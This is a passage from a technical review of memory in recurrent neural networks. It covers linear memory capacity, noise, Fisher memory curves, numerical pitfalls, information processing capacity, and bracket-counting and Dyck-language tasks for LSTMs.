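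With 400 units and r = 0.98, a ring recovers each of the last 400 inputs almost perfectly. With r = 0.999, it recovers 55% of each of them, 25% of each of the 400 inputs before those, and so on, and the total is still 400. Jaeger measured a similar pattern in a linear network of 400 units whose weight matrix was close to a pure rotation, scaled by 0.999. The capacity started at only about 0.5 and extended far beyond 400 steps, while the total stayed close to 400. The total alone is not enough to tell whether such a network recovers the latest input accurately.

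### Noise

In the ring with r = 0.98, the oldest of the 400 inputs has shrunk to about 0.0003 of its original size, so even slight noise would hide it. White and colleagues add a random disturbance ηₜ to every unit at every step:

hₜ = W hₜ₋₁ + v xₜ + ηₜ.

The input vector v has length 1, and each component of ηₜ has variance ε. In the geometric picture, the past disturbances are additional perpendicular vectors, and the length of the vectors e is now split between inputs and noise. The total is therefore N minus the noise's share.

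A delay line whose links multiply by r then has

m(k) = r²ᵏ / (r²ᵏ + ε(1 + r² + … + r²ᵏ)).

When ε = 0.0001, the noise in each unit has 1% of the input's standard deviation. At this noise level, a line of 400 units with r = 1 recovers 96% of the oldest input, while one with r = 0.99 recovers about 6%. Without noise, both lines would have perfect recall.

White and colleagues studied orthogonal networks, in which W rotates the state and shrinks it by a factor r. The network never discards an input completely, so old inputs interfere with new ones unless they shrink. But shrinking also makes them harder to distinguish from the noise. For 400 units and ε = 0.0001, r² = 0.98 maximized how far back the network could recover at least half the input's variance.

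If the noise in each unit stays the same, additional units soon stop helping. For large N, White and colleagues find

m(k) = r²ᵏ / (r²ᵏ + ε/(1 − r²)),

which does not contain N at all. For small ε, even the best choice of r reaches back only about 1/(2.7ε) steps before the recovered share falls below half. At ε = 0.01, this is 37 steps, whether the network has a thousand units or a million. The reach grows in proportion to N only if both the noise variance and 1 − r² shrink as 1/N. In their simulations, networks with independent Gaussian weights did not achieve proportional growth at all.

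*Memory Uncertainty Relation and Harmonic Memory in Random Recurrent Networks* (Haruna and Nakajima, 2026) compares the best readout with a simpler one that weights each unit by its covariance with the past input being reconstructed and ignores everything else in the state. The simpler readout's score is a lower bound on m(k). In a delay line, the two scores are equal because each past input has its own direction in the state. In orthogonal networks, the gap between the scores closes as N grows. In noisy Gaussian networks, the gap seems to remain, so the best readout must also use the pattern of the other signals and the noise to cancel them.

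They also found that noise can increase memory if the readout ignores every direction in which the state has less than some minimum variance. In a delay line with r² = 0.9 and a cutoff of 0.1, only 22 directions exceed the cutoff without noise, so total memory is 22 however long the line is. At ε = 0.005, the noise lifts six more directions above the cutoff. By the formula for the delay line, total memory then rises to about 23.2, although each input on its own is slightly harder to recover. The noise adds no information about the inputs, but it stops the readout from discarding some that the state already held.

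### The Fisher memory curve

So far, every input except the wanted one has acted as interference, so m(k) depends on what else arrives. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, measure how strongly one past input affects the current state, relative to the noise. Their tool is Fisher information, which describes how sharply a probability distribution changes when a parameter changes. Here the distribution is that of the noisy state and the parameter is the input from k steps ago. For a linear network,

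J(k) = (Wᵏv)ᵀ C⁻¹ (Wᵏv),

where Wᵏv is what remains of an input of size 1 after k steps, and C is the covariance of the noise that has built up in the state. If all other inputs are known, no unbiased estimate of this input can have a variance below 1/J(k). Plotted against k, J(k) is the Fisher memory curve. Ganguli and colleagues express it relative to the signal-to-noise ratio of the input, 1/ε, which amounts to multiplying J(k) by ε.

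For the single decaying unit, an input of size 1 shrinks to aᵏ after k steps, and the accumulated noise has variance ε/(1 − a²). The relative curve is therefore (1 − a²)a²ᵏ, the same expression as before, and it again sums to 1.

Ganguli and colleagues prove that adding units leaves the total at exactly 1 if the network's connection matrix is normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are at right angles, as in symmetric and orthogonal matrices. Such a network is equivalent to N independent decaying units, one along each eigenvector. Each contributes the single-unit total of 1 multiplied by the squared share of the input it receives, and these squared shares add up to 1 because v has length 1. The choice of decay rates changes how the network's information is spread over time, but not the total.

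A noise-free orthogonal network of 400 units can have a total memory capacity of 400 and a Fisher total of 1 because the Fisher total is a multiple of the input's signal-to-noise ratio, which grows as the noise shrinks. At ε = 0.0001 that ratio is 10,000. Spreading it evenly over 400 delays would leave a ratio of 25 for each, enough to recover 96% of the variance if nothing else interfered.

The limited total of J(k) across delays also explains the limit that White and colleagues found. In a large orthogonal network with fixed noise, their formula amounts to m(k) = J(k)/(1 + J(k)), so at least half the variance is recoverable when J(k) is at least 1. With a total of 1/ε, J(k) can be at least 1 for at most 1/ε delays. The network reaches about 37% of that maximum because J(k) decays exponentially and is higher than necessary for recent inputs.

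Tiňo and Rodan (2012) show in *Short Term Memory Quantifications in Input-Driven Linear Dynamical Systems* that, under some conditions on the matrices, the noise-free m(k) equals εJ(k) plus a positive remainder. For a normal network that attains the full capacity N, the εJ(k) terms sum to 1 and the remainders sum to N − 1. They also point out that J(k) depends only on the network, not on the input stream.

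### Amplification and saturation

A delay line is not normal, and its Fisher total can exceed 1. If each link multiplies by a gain g, an input that entered at the first unit has size gᵏ after k steps, and the noise beside it has variance ε(1 + g² + … + g²ᵏ). The relative Fisher information is the ratio of signal to noise:

εJ(k) = g²ᵏ / (1 + g² + … + g²ᵏ).

When the gain g is below 1, these terms shrink exponentially. At g = 1 they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows only logarithmically. When g is above 1, they level off at 1 − 1/g² because the line amplifies the signal before most of the noise enters, so their sum grows in proportion to N.

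| Gain per link | Fisher total, 100 units | Fisher total, 1,000 units | Size of an input at unit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 19 | 176 | 12,500 |
| 2 | 75 | 750 | 6 × 10²⁹ |

Ganguli and colleagues prove that no linear network of N units can exceed N. A network can reach this bound only if it contains a feedforward chain of this kind, possibly hidden among other connections, and its input weights feed the start of the chain.

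The last column of the table shows why this is of limited use in practice. A tanh unit cannot exceed 1, and neurons have a limited range too. For networks whose units saturate, Ganguli and colleagues lower the bound to √N. A chain that fans out can reach this bound, at least in order of magnitude. In the chain Ganguli describes, the k-th layer has about k neurons and the connections weaken as 1/k. More neurons carry the signal in each successive layer, so averaging over them cancels part of the noise without any neuron having to respond more strongly. A chain of 135 layers takes about 9,000 neurons and holds an input for 135 steps. If a single neuron holds an input for 10 milliseconds, the chain holds it for 1.35 seconds.

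### Fisher information in 2026

The original theory applies to stable networks that have been running forever. In a network that never shrinks its state, the accumulated noise grows without limit, so the curve is undefined. *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems* (Jeonghoon Lee, 2026) instead starts from a known state and considers a window of n steps. For every linear network and every n, the relative Fisher total, averaged over all directions of the input vector v, is exactly 1. The total is 1 in every direction if the network is normal, and otherwise it is higher in some directions and lower in the rest.

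This rule also holds for the amplifying chain. With 100 units and a gain of 2, an input at the first unit has a total of 75. The totals for 100 perpendicular directions average 1, so they sum to 100, and inputs at the other 99 units have a combined total of only 25.

Lee measured the size of this effect in networks of 32 units that rotate their state in stretched coordinates. When the longest axis was 10 times the shortest, the best input direction had a total of 4.3 and the worst 0.045. At a ratio of 100, the best had 7.7 and the worst 0.0008. Random input weights would therefore gain nothing on average, so any gain would depend on training finding a good direction. In a related task, Lee kept the recurrent weights fixed and trained only the input weights and the readout. The trained input weights reached a median of more than 99.8% of the best possible information, compared with 14% to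 26% for random directions. Whether training also finds such directions in nonlinear networks with trainable recurrent weights remains untested.

*Information dynamics and Memory in Neural Networks through Fisher Information Diffusion* (2026) derives how Fisher information moves between populations of units in nonlinear networks. A common rule of thumb is to scale the recurrent weights so that the largest eigenvalue has a magnitude near 1, where the network neither forgets quickly nor becomes chaotic. According to the paper, this is necessary for reliable memory but not sufficient, because the connections must also suit the places where input enters and output leaves. In *Understanding Memory in Neural Networks through Fisher Information Diffusion*, Qin and Sharpee derive a rule for choosing initial weights and report faster training. Their tests included the copying task.

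### A stream compared with a single vector

Weights that are ideal for a single vector can be nearly useless for a stream. The identity matrix solves the single-vector task at any delay, but it adds up the numbers of a stream, so after 1,000 steps a readout recovers only 0.1% of the variance of each number. A delay line of 100 units, by contrast, returns each of the last 100 inputs exactly but loses a number that arrived 101 steps ago, even if nothing followed it.

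The single-vector task thus measures how many numbers a network can hold when it can stop writing to memory, while Jaeger's test measures how much of its recent history a network retains when it must record every input. The curve m(k) shows how far back that history goes. Jaeger's test does not reward ignoring inputs, so it does not measure a gated network's ability to keep one important number by closing its gates to the rest.

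Lee tested both situations. A network of 32 units received inputs for 24 steps and passed its state to a separate store of 16 units. In one version the connection stayed open, so later noise from the network kept entering the store, and in the other it closed after step 24, much as an LSTM's input gate can. At step 4,096, the closed store had a relative Fisher information of 0.19 about its oldest input, compared with 0.0006 for the open store. Even in the closed store, a readout trained for one delay fell to chance at others because the store kept rotating its contents. Once Lee corrected the readout for the known rotation, it made the same decisions as before.

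## Why total memory capacity can fail to distinguish networks

Researchers have often used total memory capacity to compare network designs, on the assumption that a better design has a higher total. For linear networks without noise, almost all designs have the same total. That total is the rank, or number of linearly independent columns, of the controllability matrix

[v, Wv, W²v, …, Wᴺ⁻¹v],

where W holds the recurrent weights and v the input weights. The name comes from control theory, where full rank means that a suitable series of inputs can steer the system into any state. Jaeger showed that the total is N exactly when the rank is full, and the proof by Gonon and colleagues extends this to lower ranks, under mild conditions on the eigenvalues.

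Random weights almost surely give full rank. The N columns are linearly dependent only if their determinant, which is a polynomial in the weights, is exactly zero. This has probability zero when the weights come from continuous distributions. A linear network of 100 units therefore has a total memory capacity of 100 whether its weights are Gaussian or uniform. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024) conclude in *Memory of recurrent networks* that the total capacity of such networks is already at its maximum.

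This holds only for uncorrelated inputs. In a 15-unit example from Gonon and colleagues, total memory capacity rose above 15 as soon as successive inputs were correlated, and kept rising as the correlation increased.

### Why many measurements came out lower

Many published measurements of linear networks fell short of N. Ballarin and colleagues trace the gap to numerical error.

Repeated multiplication by W leaves vectors pointing mostly along the directions that W shrinks least, so the later columns of the controllability matrix become nearly parallel to combinations of the earlier ones. A new column adds to the rank only if part of it is perpendicular to all earlier columns. Ballarin and colleagues found that after j multiplications, the length of this part is close to the product of the j largest eigenvalue magnitudes. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix spread roughly evenly over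 a disc in the complex plane, so many are well below the largest in magnitude and the product shrinks fast as j grows.

With 100 units and a disc of radius 0.9, this estimate gives the new part a length of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ after 50 multiplications and 3 × 10⁻²⁵ after 99. The usual formula for m(k), the share of variance recovered at delay k, inverts the covariance matrix of the state, which contains the squares of these lengths. The squares fall below the relative precision of 64-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, after about 60 multiplications. The remaining directions are then numerically indistinguishable from zero, so the measured total comes out far below 100. A random rotation scaled by 0.9 avoids the problem because all its eigenvalues have magnitude 0.9. Its new part still has a length of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ after 99 multiplications.

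Sampling error raises the estimate instead. A readout with N adjustable weights can fit part of any target by chance, even one that the state contains no information about. Over a run of T steps, this adds about N/(T − k) to the estimate at delay k. For an example from Ballarin and colleagues with 100 units and delays up to 500, this formula gives a total overestimate of about 5 for a run of 10,000 steps and almost 70 for a run of 1,000. The simpler readout of Haruna and Nakajima, which weights each unit by its covariance with the target, overestimates less. In their networks of 800 units, its overestimate was about 66% as large as the first readout's for orthogonal weights and 22% as large for Gaussian ones.

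Ballarin and colleagues propose a method that needs neither a simulated input nor a matrix inversion. They continue the series of columns well beyond N and place them side by side in a matrix K. In exact arithmetic, the values of m(k) are the diagonal entries of

Kᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹K.

They then factor K into its singular value decomposition, UΣQᵀ. U and Q each have columns of length 1 that are at right angles to one another, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains all the very small numbers. When these factors replace K in the formula, U and Σ cancel and only QQᵀ remains.

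The resulting curve can still have bumps, although in theory a noise-free linear network never recovers an older input better than a newer one. Ballarin and colleagues smooth out the bumps by averaging over 1,000 random choices of v. This is justified because, as they also prove, v has no effect on m(k) in such networks as long as the rank is full. Along the eigenvectors of W, the input weights only scale each component of the state, and a linear readout can undo that scaling.

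The method always returns a total of N if K has enough columns, because Q has N unit-norm columns and the diagonal entries of QQᵀ therefore add up to N for any network. So the method's agreement with the theory is not independent evidence that the total is N. Its useful output is the shape of the curve.

According to Ballarin and colleagues, several design recommendations rested on numerical error. For example, in 2020 Gallicchio recommended sparse connections, and Aceituno and colleagues suggested circulant matrices, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Both recommendations were meant to raise total memory capacity, which was already at its maximum.

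Some of this advice may still be useful in practice. A readout trained in 64-bit arithmetic is subject to the same rounding errors as the measurement, and the noise in a physical device is far larger than 10⁻¹⁶. When White and colleagues added noise, orthogonal networks could recall inputs over delays proportional to network size, but Gaussian networks could not. The low figures are wrong as estimates of the exact total, but they reflect a difference in how much memory a real readout can use.

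### The same weights with a total of 1 or N

A nonlinear network can have a total below N even in exact arithmetic, but a low total doesn't necessarily reflect the network's weights. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, prove that the same weights can give either the lowest or the highest total, depending only on the scale of the inputs.

The theorem assumes independent inputs that are +σ or −σ with equal probability. The activation function s leaves numbers near zero unchanged, returns exactly −1 or 1 for numbers far from zero, and rises smoothly in between. The theorem also assumes that there is no noise, that all input weights are nonzero, and that W shortens every vector by at least some fixed factor.

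For an example with 100 units, let W shorten every vector to at most 90% of its length, and let the input weights have magnitudes between 0.5 and 1. Let s leave numbers of magnitude up to 0.5 unchanged and return −1 or 1 for numbers of magnitude above 2.

With σ = 25, the current input contributes at least 12.5 in magnitude to every unit. The previous state has 100 components between −1 and 1, so its length is at most 10, and at most 9 after multiplication by W. The current input therefore always outweighs the previous state, and the sum at every unit exceeds 2 in magnitude. All units saturate, so the state takes only two values, one for each sign of the input. The readout recovers the current input perfectly and earlier inputs not at all, so the total memory capacity is 1.

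With σ = 0.004, each input adds a vector of length at most 0.04 to the state. Older contributions shrink by at least 10% per step, so the length of the state never exceeds 0.04/(1 − 0.9) = 0.4. Every unit therefore stays in the range where s leaves its input unchanged, so the network is exactly linear and its total memory capacity is almost surely 100.

The total of 1 depends on the inputs having only two values. If the inputs were Gaussian, a saturated unit would return only the sign of the current input, which recovers 2/π, or 64%, of its variance, so the total would approach 0.64 as σ grew. The argument for small inputs works for any bounded input. The common activation tanh is never exactly linear or saturated, but Ballarin and colleagues point out that rounding makes it both on a computer, over different ranges of x. In 64-bit arithmetic, tanh(x) rounds to x when x is below about 10⁻⁸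 and to 1 when x is above about 19.

The theorem covers only the two ends of the range. Ballarin and colleagues also say that a suitable σ can produce any total in between. This would follow if the total changed continuously with σ, but they do not prove that it does. Their evidence is a simulation of 30-unit networks with three kinds of random W. As σ grew, the total eventually dropped to 1 for all three kinds, but only some of the networks came close to 30 at small σ. They note that numerical problems prevent precise estimates at small σ, even when a network is practically linear.

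### Whether the measure has practical value

Ballarin and colleagues conclude that total memory capacity has "no practical value", though they allow that it may offer some insight into how a given model handles a given input. Haruna and Nakajima disagree. They recommend looking at the whole curve m(k), not just its sum. They also include noise and treat the input scale as an experimental setting.

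The curve distinguishes a delay line from a slowly decaying rotation with the same total memory capacity, which resolves the objection about linear networks. The objection about input scale remains, because the curve also changes with σ. In the example with 100 units, it drops to zero after delay 0 when σ = 25.

Fixing the input scale, or testing a range of scales, helps more. The network receives only the product v xₜ, so making the inputs ten times smaller has the same effect as making the input weights ten times smaller. The theorem can therefore be read as comparing networks with different input weights, and a measure isn't flawed just because it gives such networks different scores. Haruna and Nakajima add that sensitivity to the input scale can be an advantage with physical systems, whose internal structure is hard to adjust.

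Without noise, a designer can reach the maximum total by making the inputs tiny, but with noise, inputs that are too small lower the total. By White and colleagues' formula, a linear delay line of 100 units with noise of standard deviation 0.001 in each unit has a total of about 98 at σ = 0.05 but only 40 at σ = 0.005. Very large inputs saturate a nonlinear network, so its total peaks at an intermediate input scale. Noise also affects how the total grows with the number of units. *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity* (2025) simulated networks of 1,000 tanh units with noise of standard deviation 0.1. As the readout used more of the units, the total rose more and more slowly, whereas in a noise-free linear network it would have risen by one for each unit.

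We can learn very little about a network from its total memory capacity without knowing the input scale and the noise level. But if an experimenter states both and reports m(k), the result is an ordinary measurement of performance on one task, so it is too strong to say that the total has "no practical value".

### Information processing capacity

A nonlinear network with a low total memory capacity may still contain plenty of information about past inputs, in a form that linear recall does not measure. *Information processing capacity of dynamical systems* (Dambre, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2012) extended the measure to include nonlinear functions of past inputs. A linear readout has to reproduce targets such as the product xₜ₋₁xₜ₋₂ as well as single inputs such as xₜ₋₃. Each target's score is again the share of its variance that the readout recovers, and the information processing capacity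 is the sum of these scores.

The targets must be uncorrelated, or the sum would count the same information twice. For inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks* uses products of Legendre polynomials, where each factor can refer to a different past input. The first three polynomials are x, (3x² − 1)/2 and (5x³ − 3x)/2. The targets of degree one are the past inputs themselves, so their scores add up to the ordinary total memory capacity, as *OpenPRC* (2026) points out.

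The sum still cannot exceed N, because the earlier proof relies only on the targets being orthogonal, which uncorrelated targets are. Dambre and colleagues also show that the sum equals the number of linearly independent units if the network has fading memory, meaning that the influence of old inputs dies away. So this total doesn't distinguish between noise-free networks with N independent units either, though they differ in how it is divided among the targets.

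Consider a single unit that returns the cube of the current input. For a uniform input between −1 and 1,

x³ = 0.6 · x + 0.4 · (5x³ − 3x)/2.

The linear term accounts for 84% of the variance of x³ and the cubic polynomial for the other 16%, so the unit contributes 0.84 to linear recall and 0.16 to nonlinear computation. A unit that returned x would contribute 1 and 0, and one that returned xₜ₋₁xₜ₋₂ would contribute 0 and 1. A network can thus compute more nonlinear functions only if its linear recall falls. Dambre and colleagues found this trade-off in simulations of a recurrent network and two other dynamical systems.

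The broader measure also helps explain why linear recall falls as inputs get stronger. At moderate strength, nonlinear computation replaces at least part of the lost recall. Once every unit is saturated, as in the example with σ = 25, all 100 units are identical except for sign, so only one is independent. The information processing capacity is then also 1, and the earlier inputs are completely lost.

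Even the broader total can hide large differences. Chen, Nishioka and colleagues (2026), in *Local information processing capacity*, compared a simulated echo state network, a graphene device in which ions move and a crystal that carries spin waves. Each supplied 120 signals to its readout, so the maximum total was 120. The measured totals were 45.3, 44.6 and 48.7. A system can fall short of the maximum because its signals are redundant or noisy.

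Chen and colleagues then calculated what each signal contributed on its own. In the echo state network, all units had similar roles and were mostly linear. In the graphene device, different electrodes stored inputs from different delays, partly because some received delayed copies of the input.

They used these profiles to choose 160 of 960 signals from the graphene device for a task that combines a quadratic function with the input from ten steps earlier. The normalized error was 0.112, compared with 0.145 when they chose the signals with the largest readout weights, 0.177 on average when they chose at random, and 0.088 when they used all 960. They could not have used total memory capacity to make this choice, because it does not describe individual signals.

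### A sharp transition from linear to nonlinear processing

The balance between recall and computation can shift abruptly. In *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks*, Matsumura and Haga (2025) fed random bits to echo state networks of tanh units with a little noise, and varied the size of the input weights. They scored one target at a time by its squared correlation with the output, which is simpler than the full sum used by Dambre and colleagues.

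Matsumura and Haga's main target was a delayed XOR, which compares the current bit with an earlier one, say from ten steps before, and is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A linear network scores zero on this task because neither bit alone correlates with the answer. The tanh networks also scored zero when the input weights were small. Once the weights passed a threshold, the score rose steeply, and more so in larger networks. Matsumura and Haga infer that an infinitely large network would jump from one regime to the other, based on how the steepness of the rise and the position of the threshold changed with network size, but they do not prove it.

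The threshold was proportional to the cube root of the noise's standard deviation, so reducing the noise a thousandfold lowered the threshold tenfold. Matsumura and Haga argue that the overall signal-to-noise ratio cannot explain this, because the threshold would then be proportional to the standard deviation itself. This cube-root relationship is probably because tanh(x) is approximately x − x³/3 for small x, so the nonlinear part of the state grows with the cube of the input strength. The readout can use that part once it is large enough relative to the noise.

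The threshold remained even without added noise. It moved to weaker inputs when Matsumura and Haga used higher-precision arithmetic, which suggests that rounding errors had been acting as noise.

The result was the opposite when the network had to recall the bit from 30 steps earlier. The score was high for weak inputs and fell to zero as the network became nonlinear. The input strength at which this happened did not depend on the noise, whereas less noise lowers the XOR threshold. A network with little enough noise should therefore be able to do both tasks over some range of input strengths. The trade-off limits the sum over all targets, so it does not prevent a large network from doing well on both.

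## Counting open brackets of several types among noise symbols

In bracket counting, a network must keep running totals that only a few symbols should change, rather than reproduce its inputs as in reconstruction tasks. Collins and colleagues give the network ten parallel streams of symbols, with one symbol from each stream at every step. Each stream has its own bracket type, and the network must report how many brackets of that type are open in that stream at the end.

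All streams use the same 30 symbols: opening and closing brackets of ten types, and ten noise letters from a to j. Half of the symbols in the streams are noise letters and the rest are brackets. One-hot coding takes 30 input components per stream, or 300 in total. The answer for each stream is a digit from 0 to 9, and the loss is the sum of ten cross-entropies, one per stream. The network answers only once, at step 175, so it gets no direct training signal about its earlier counts.

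Within a stream, brackets of the other nine types are noise too. Collins and colleagues give the example string `( a { a { b } [ [ ] )`, written here with curly brackets instead of their angle brackets. The table shows the count after each symbol for three streams that happen to receive this string.

| Symbol | ( | a | { | a | { | b | } | [ | [ | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
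| Stream that counts { } | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stream that counts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stream that counts [ ] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The curly-bracket stream has to ignore eight of the eleven symbols, including five brackets.

Counts stop at 9. The most natural reading of the definition by Collins and colleagues is that the count itself is capped, so after ten opening brackets it is 9, and one closing bracket then takes it to 8, although nine brackets are still open. The definition could also mean that the network tracks the true count and reports at most 9.

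They also do not say what happens when a closing bracket arrives while the count is zero. This must be common, because the symbols are random and the first relevant bracket in a stream is as likely to be closing as opening. The generator might avoid such brackets, the count might stay at zero, or the network might have to remember a deficit that later opening brackets cancel. The answer is never negative, but that doesn't show which of these happens.

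*Input Switched Affine Networks* (Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) uses a smaller version of the task, with a single string, two bracket types, one noise letter and counts from 0 to 5. The network outputs both counts one step late, so it must store them for at least that long.

### How much the network has to store

Ten counts, each from 0 to 9, have 10¹⁰ possible combinations, so a state that can represent all of them needs 10 log₂ 10, or about 33 bits. But high counts are rare, so the average information is lower.

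The estimate assumes that all 20 bracket symbols are equally likely, that symbols and streams are independent, and that a closing bracket has no effect when the count is zero. Each symbol then has a 1/40 chance of being the stream's own opening bracket and a 1/40 chance of being its closing bracket, so only 5% of symbols, or about nine in 175, are relevant to a stream.

Let S be the number of relevant opening brackets minus the number of relevant closing ones. S has a mean of 0 and a variance of 175/20 = 8.75. If we leave out the ceiling, which hardly matters here, a standard result for random walks gives

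P(count = r) = P(S = r) + P(S = r + 1).

The final count is 0 in about 27% of streams, 1 in 24%, 2 in 19%, 3 in 13%, 4 in 8% and higher in the remaining 9%. The average count is 1.9, and only about 0.3% of streams end at the ceiling. The entropy of this distribution, the average number of bits needed to specify the count, is 2.6 bits per stream, or 26 bits for ten independent streams.

A network with no memory can still learn how common each count is, which gives a baseline total loss of 26 bits, or about 18 nats.

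The rule for closing brackets that arrive when the count is zero affects the estimate. Under the assumptions above, this happens to about 1.9 of the 4.4 relevant closing brackets in an average stream. If the network had to remember deficits, the answer would be 0 more often and contain only about 2.1 bits per stream. But the network would also have to distinguish negative values, and shortly before the end it would need to hold about 3.6 bits per stream to guarantee the right answer.

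### Updating compared with storing

The standard copying task requires 30 bits of storage, close to the 26 bits here, but no new information arrives during its delay. In the counting task, each of the ten streams supplies about 4.8 bits of new information at every step. Together they supply about 8,400 bits over the whole sequence, of which the network needs to keep 0.3%.

The network can discard which letters appeared, their positions, and which brackets have already opened and closed. A stream's current count contains everything from the past that can affect its answer. Order still matters slightly because of the limits at 0 and 9. For instance, if closing brackets at zero have no effect, then starting from 0, an opening bracket followed by a closing one leaves the count at 0, while the reverse order leaves it at 1.

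The main difficulty is therefore probably changing the right count at the right time, rather than storing all the counts. An LSTM with 100,000 parameters, one of the sizes that Collins and colleagues trained, has roughly 65 units on this task to store ten small whole numbers. Each count changes at most once every 20 steps on average, and the network must preserve it through the symbols in between. But in about 40% of steps, at least one of the ten streams receives a bracket of its own type, so the network can rarely leave its whole state unchanged for long.

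Mistakes in updating also tend to last. The ten streams contain about 88 relevant brackets in total, so a network that mishandled 1% of them would make at least one mistake in nearly 60% of sequences, and most of these mistakes would remain at step 175. In Jaeger's reconstruction test, by contrast, an error in storing one input eventually disappears along with the input.

### Why counting does not test nesting

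In the string ( a [ ) ], the round bracket closes while the square bracket inside it is still open. If one network counts both types, its counts of open round and square brackets are 1 and 0, then 1 and 1, then 0 and 1, then 0 and 0. The string ( a [ ] ) ends with the same counts, but its brackets nest properly. A network can therefore count both types perfectly without tracking whether they nest properly.

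Bracket matching does require the network to notice. Researchers usually define it with Dyck languages, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck. Dyck-k is the set of all strings over k bracket types in which every closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open, and in which nothing remains open at the end. A grammar for it has two rules:

X → (ᵢ X )ᵢ X  or  X → nothing,

where i can be any of the k types. Starting from X and replacing each X in turn until none is left produces exactly the strings of Dyck-k. By a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger, every context-free language, a class that covers much of the syntax of programming languages, can be built from a Dyck language with simple additional operations. This is one reason why researchers use bracket matching to study hierarchical structure.

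Shuffle-2 requires each of two bracket types to balance on its own, while Dyck-2 also requires the brackets to nest correctly. *MapFormer* (2025) gives ([)] as an example of a string that Dyck-2 excludes, and *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) gives it as an example of one that belongs to Shuffle-2. After the first two symbols of ([]), which belongs to both languages, Dyck-2 allows only the square bracket to close, while Shuffle-2 allows either. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, small LSTMs learned Shuffle-2 but not Dyck-2.

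To match brackets, a network needs a stack, which is an ordered list of the open brackets where items are added and removed only at the end. Two round brackets and one square bracket can open in three orders, and each order must close differently: `(([` closes as `]))`, `([(` as `)])`, and `[((` as `))]`. The counts are the same in all three cases, so they don't determine the order in which the brackets must close.

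The network needs a different state for each stack, as it does for each string in the copying task, or it will make mistakes on some stacks. With k bracket types and exactly m open brackets, there are kᵐ possible stacks, so the state needs at least m log₂ k bits. The number of ways to divide m open brackets among k counts is smaller, at (m + k − 1)! / (m! (k − 1)!).

| Bracket types | Open brackets | Possible stacks | Possible sets of counts |
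|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 (3 bits) | 4 (2 bits) |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 (10 bits) | 11 (3.5 bits) |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 (10 bits) | 220 (7.8 bits) |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion (33 bits) | 92,378 (16.5 bits) |

Two bracket types with a depth of up to three allow 15 possible stacks and 10 possible sets of counts. The gap is small at this depth, but with two or more types, the number of stacks grows exponentially with depth, while the number of sets of counts grows only polynomially. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) uses this difference in growth to explain why a machine with a fixed number of counters cannot recognize Dyck languages with two or more types.

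With a single bracket type (Dyck-1), the depth determines the contents of the stack, so counting open brackets is enough. A high score on Dyck-1 is therefore evidence that a network can count, but not that it can match brackets.

### Closing brackets at new depths

Bernardy (2018), in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?*, began with one bracket type. The networks were trained on 512 strings of up to 14 brackets and tested on all 6,917 strings of up to 18. Every network learned to identify, with over 99% accuracy, when no further bracket could close. A counter can do the same, so Bernardy drew no conclusion about nesting and moved on to five bracket types.

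The training strings for five types all had ten brackets, so no more than five could be open at once. Bernardy scored the networks only where the next symbol was a closing bracket. On this measure, a perfect network reaches 100% and random guessing among the five types reaches 20%. Accuracy over all symbols would have been uninformative, because there are always six valid continuations and even a perfect network can guess only about 17% correctly.

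In one test with longer strings but familiar depths, Bernardy joined two balanced strings of eight brackets each and put a matching pair around them, so the last bracket had to match the first across 16 others. The LSTM's accuracy never fell below 88%. The GRU did slightly better than the LSTM over most of the string, but hardly better than chance on the last bracket.

The other test nested brackets more deeply, with up to ten open at once, twice as many as in training. Each string had five random opening brackets, then a balanced string of ten, then the five matching closing brackets. An LSTM with 40 units was right about 60% of the time at its worst point, around where the outer brackets begin to close, and close to 90% of the time near the end. The GRU got worse as the distance to the matching bracket grew, and was barely better than chance at the longest distances. With 160 units, the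 LSTM's results were smoother but still dipped at the same point, and a second layer helped only a little.

Surprisingly, the LSTM did better on the outermost brackets, which it had to store longest. Bernardy suggests that it used counting to track when the outermost bracket was due to close, and separately stored the first symbol. Counts for each type would be enough even without storing that symbol, because when only one bracket remains open, only its type has a count above zero.

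By our calculation, a network that knew the counts of all five types but nothing about their order could at best predict the five outer brackets correctly 46%, 49%, 52%, 60% and 100% of the time, in the order they close. The LSTM's improvement toward the end is therefore weak evidence of a stack, since counts alone would also produce an improvement. Its 60% accuracy at the worst point is better evidence, because counts alone would give less than 50% there. The LSTM had probably kept some information about order, but not all of it.

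Lack of capacity does not explain the errors, since ten open brackets of five types take about 23 bits, which should fit easily into 40 units. Bernardy also tested a recurrent unit with a built-in stack, which mixes push, pop and leave-unchanged operations at each step. Trained on the same strings, it made no errors at the new depths as long as its stack had enough places. Its number of parameters does not depend on the size of the stack, so what it learns about pushing and popping applies at every depth.

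Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, used a million strings, each with 100 brackets of two types. Their LSTM also had to identify the type of a closing bracket, so random guessing would be right half the time. With 50 units, it was wrong 0.38% of the time.

They then froze the trained LSTM and trained a second network to recover earlier brackets from the LSTM's state. For the fourth-to-last bracket, the second network got the type wrong less than 1.8% of the time if a later prediction still depended on it, and 33% of the time if it belonged to a pair that had already closed. The LSTM had learned to keep open brackets and forget closed ones.

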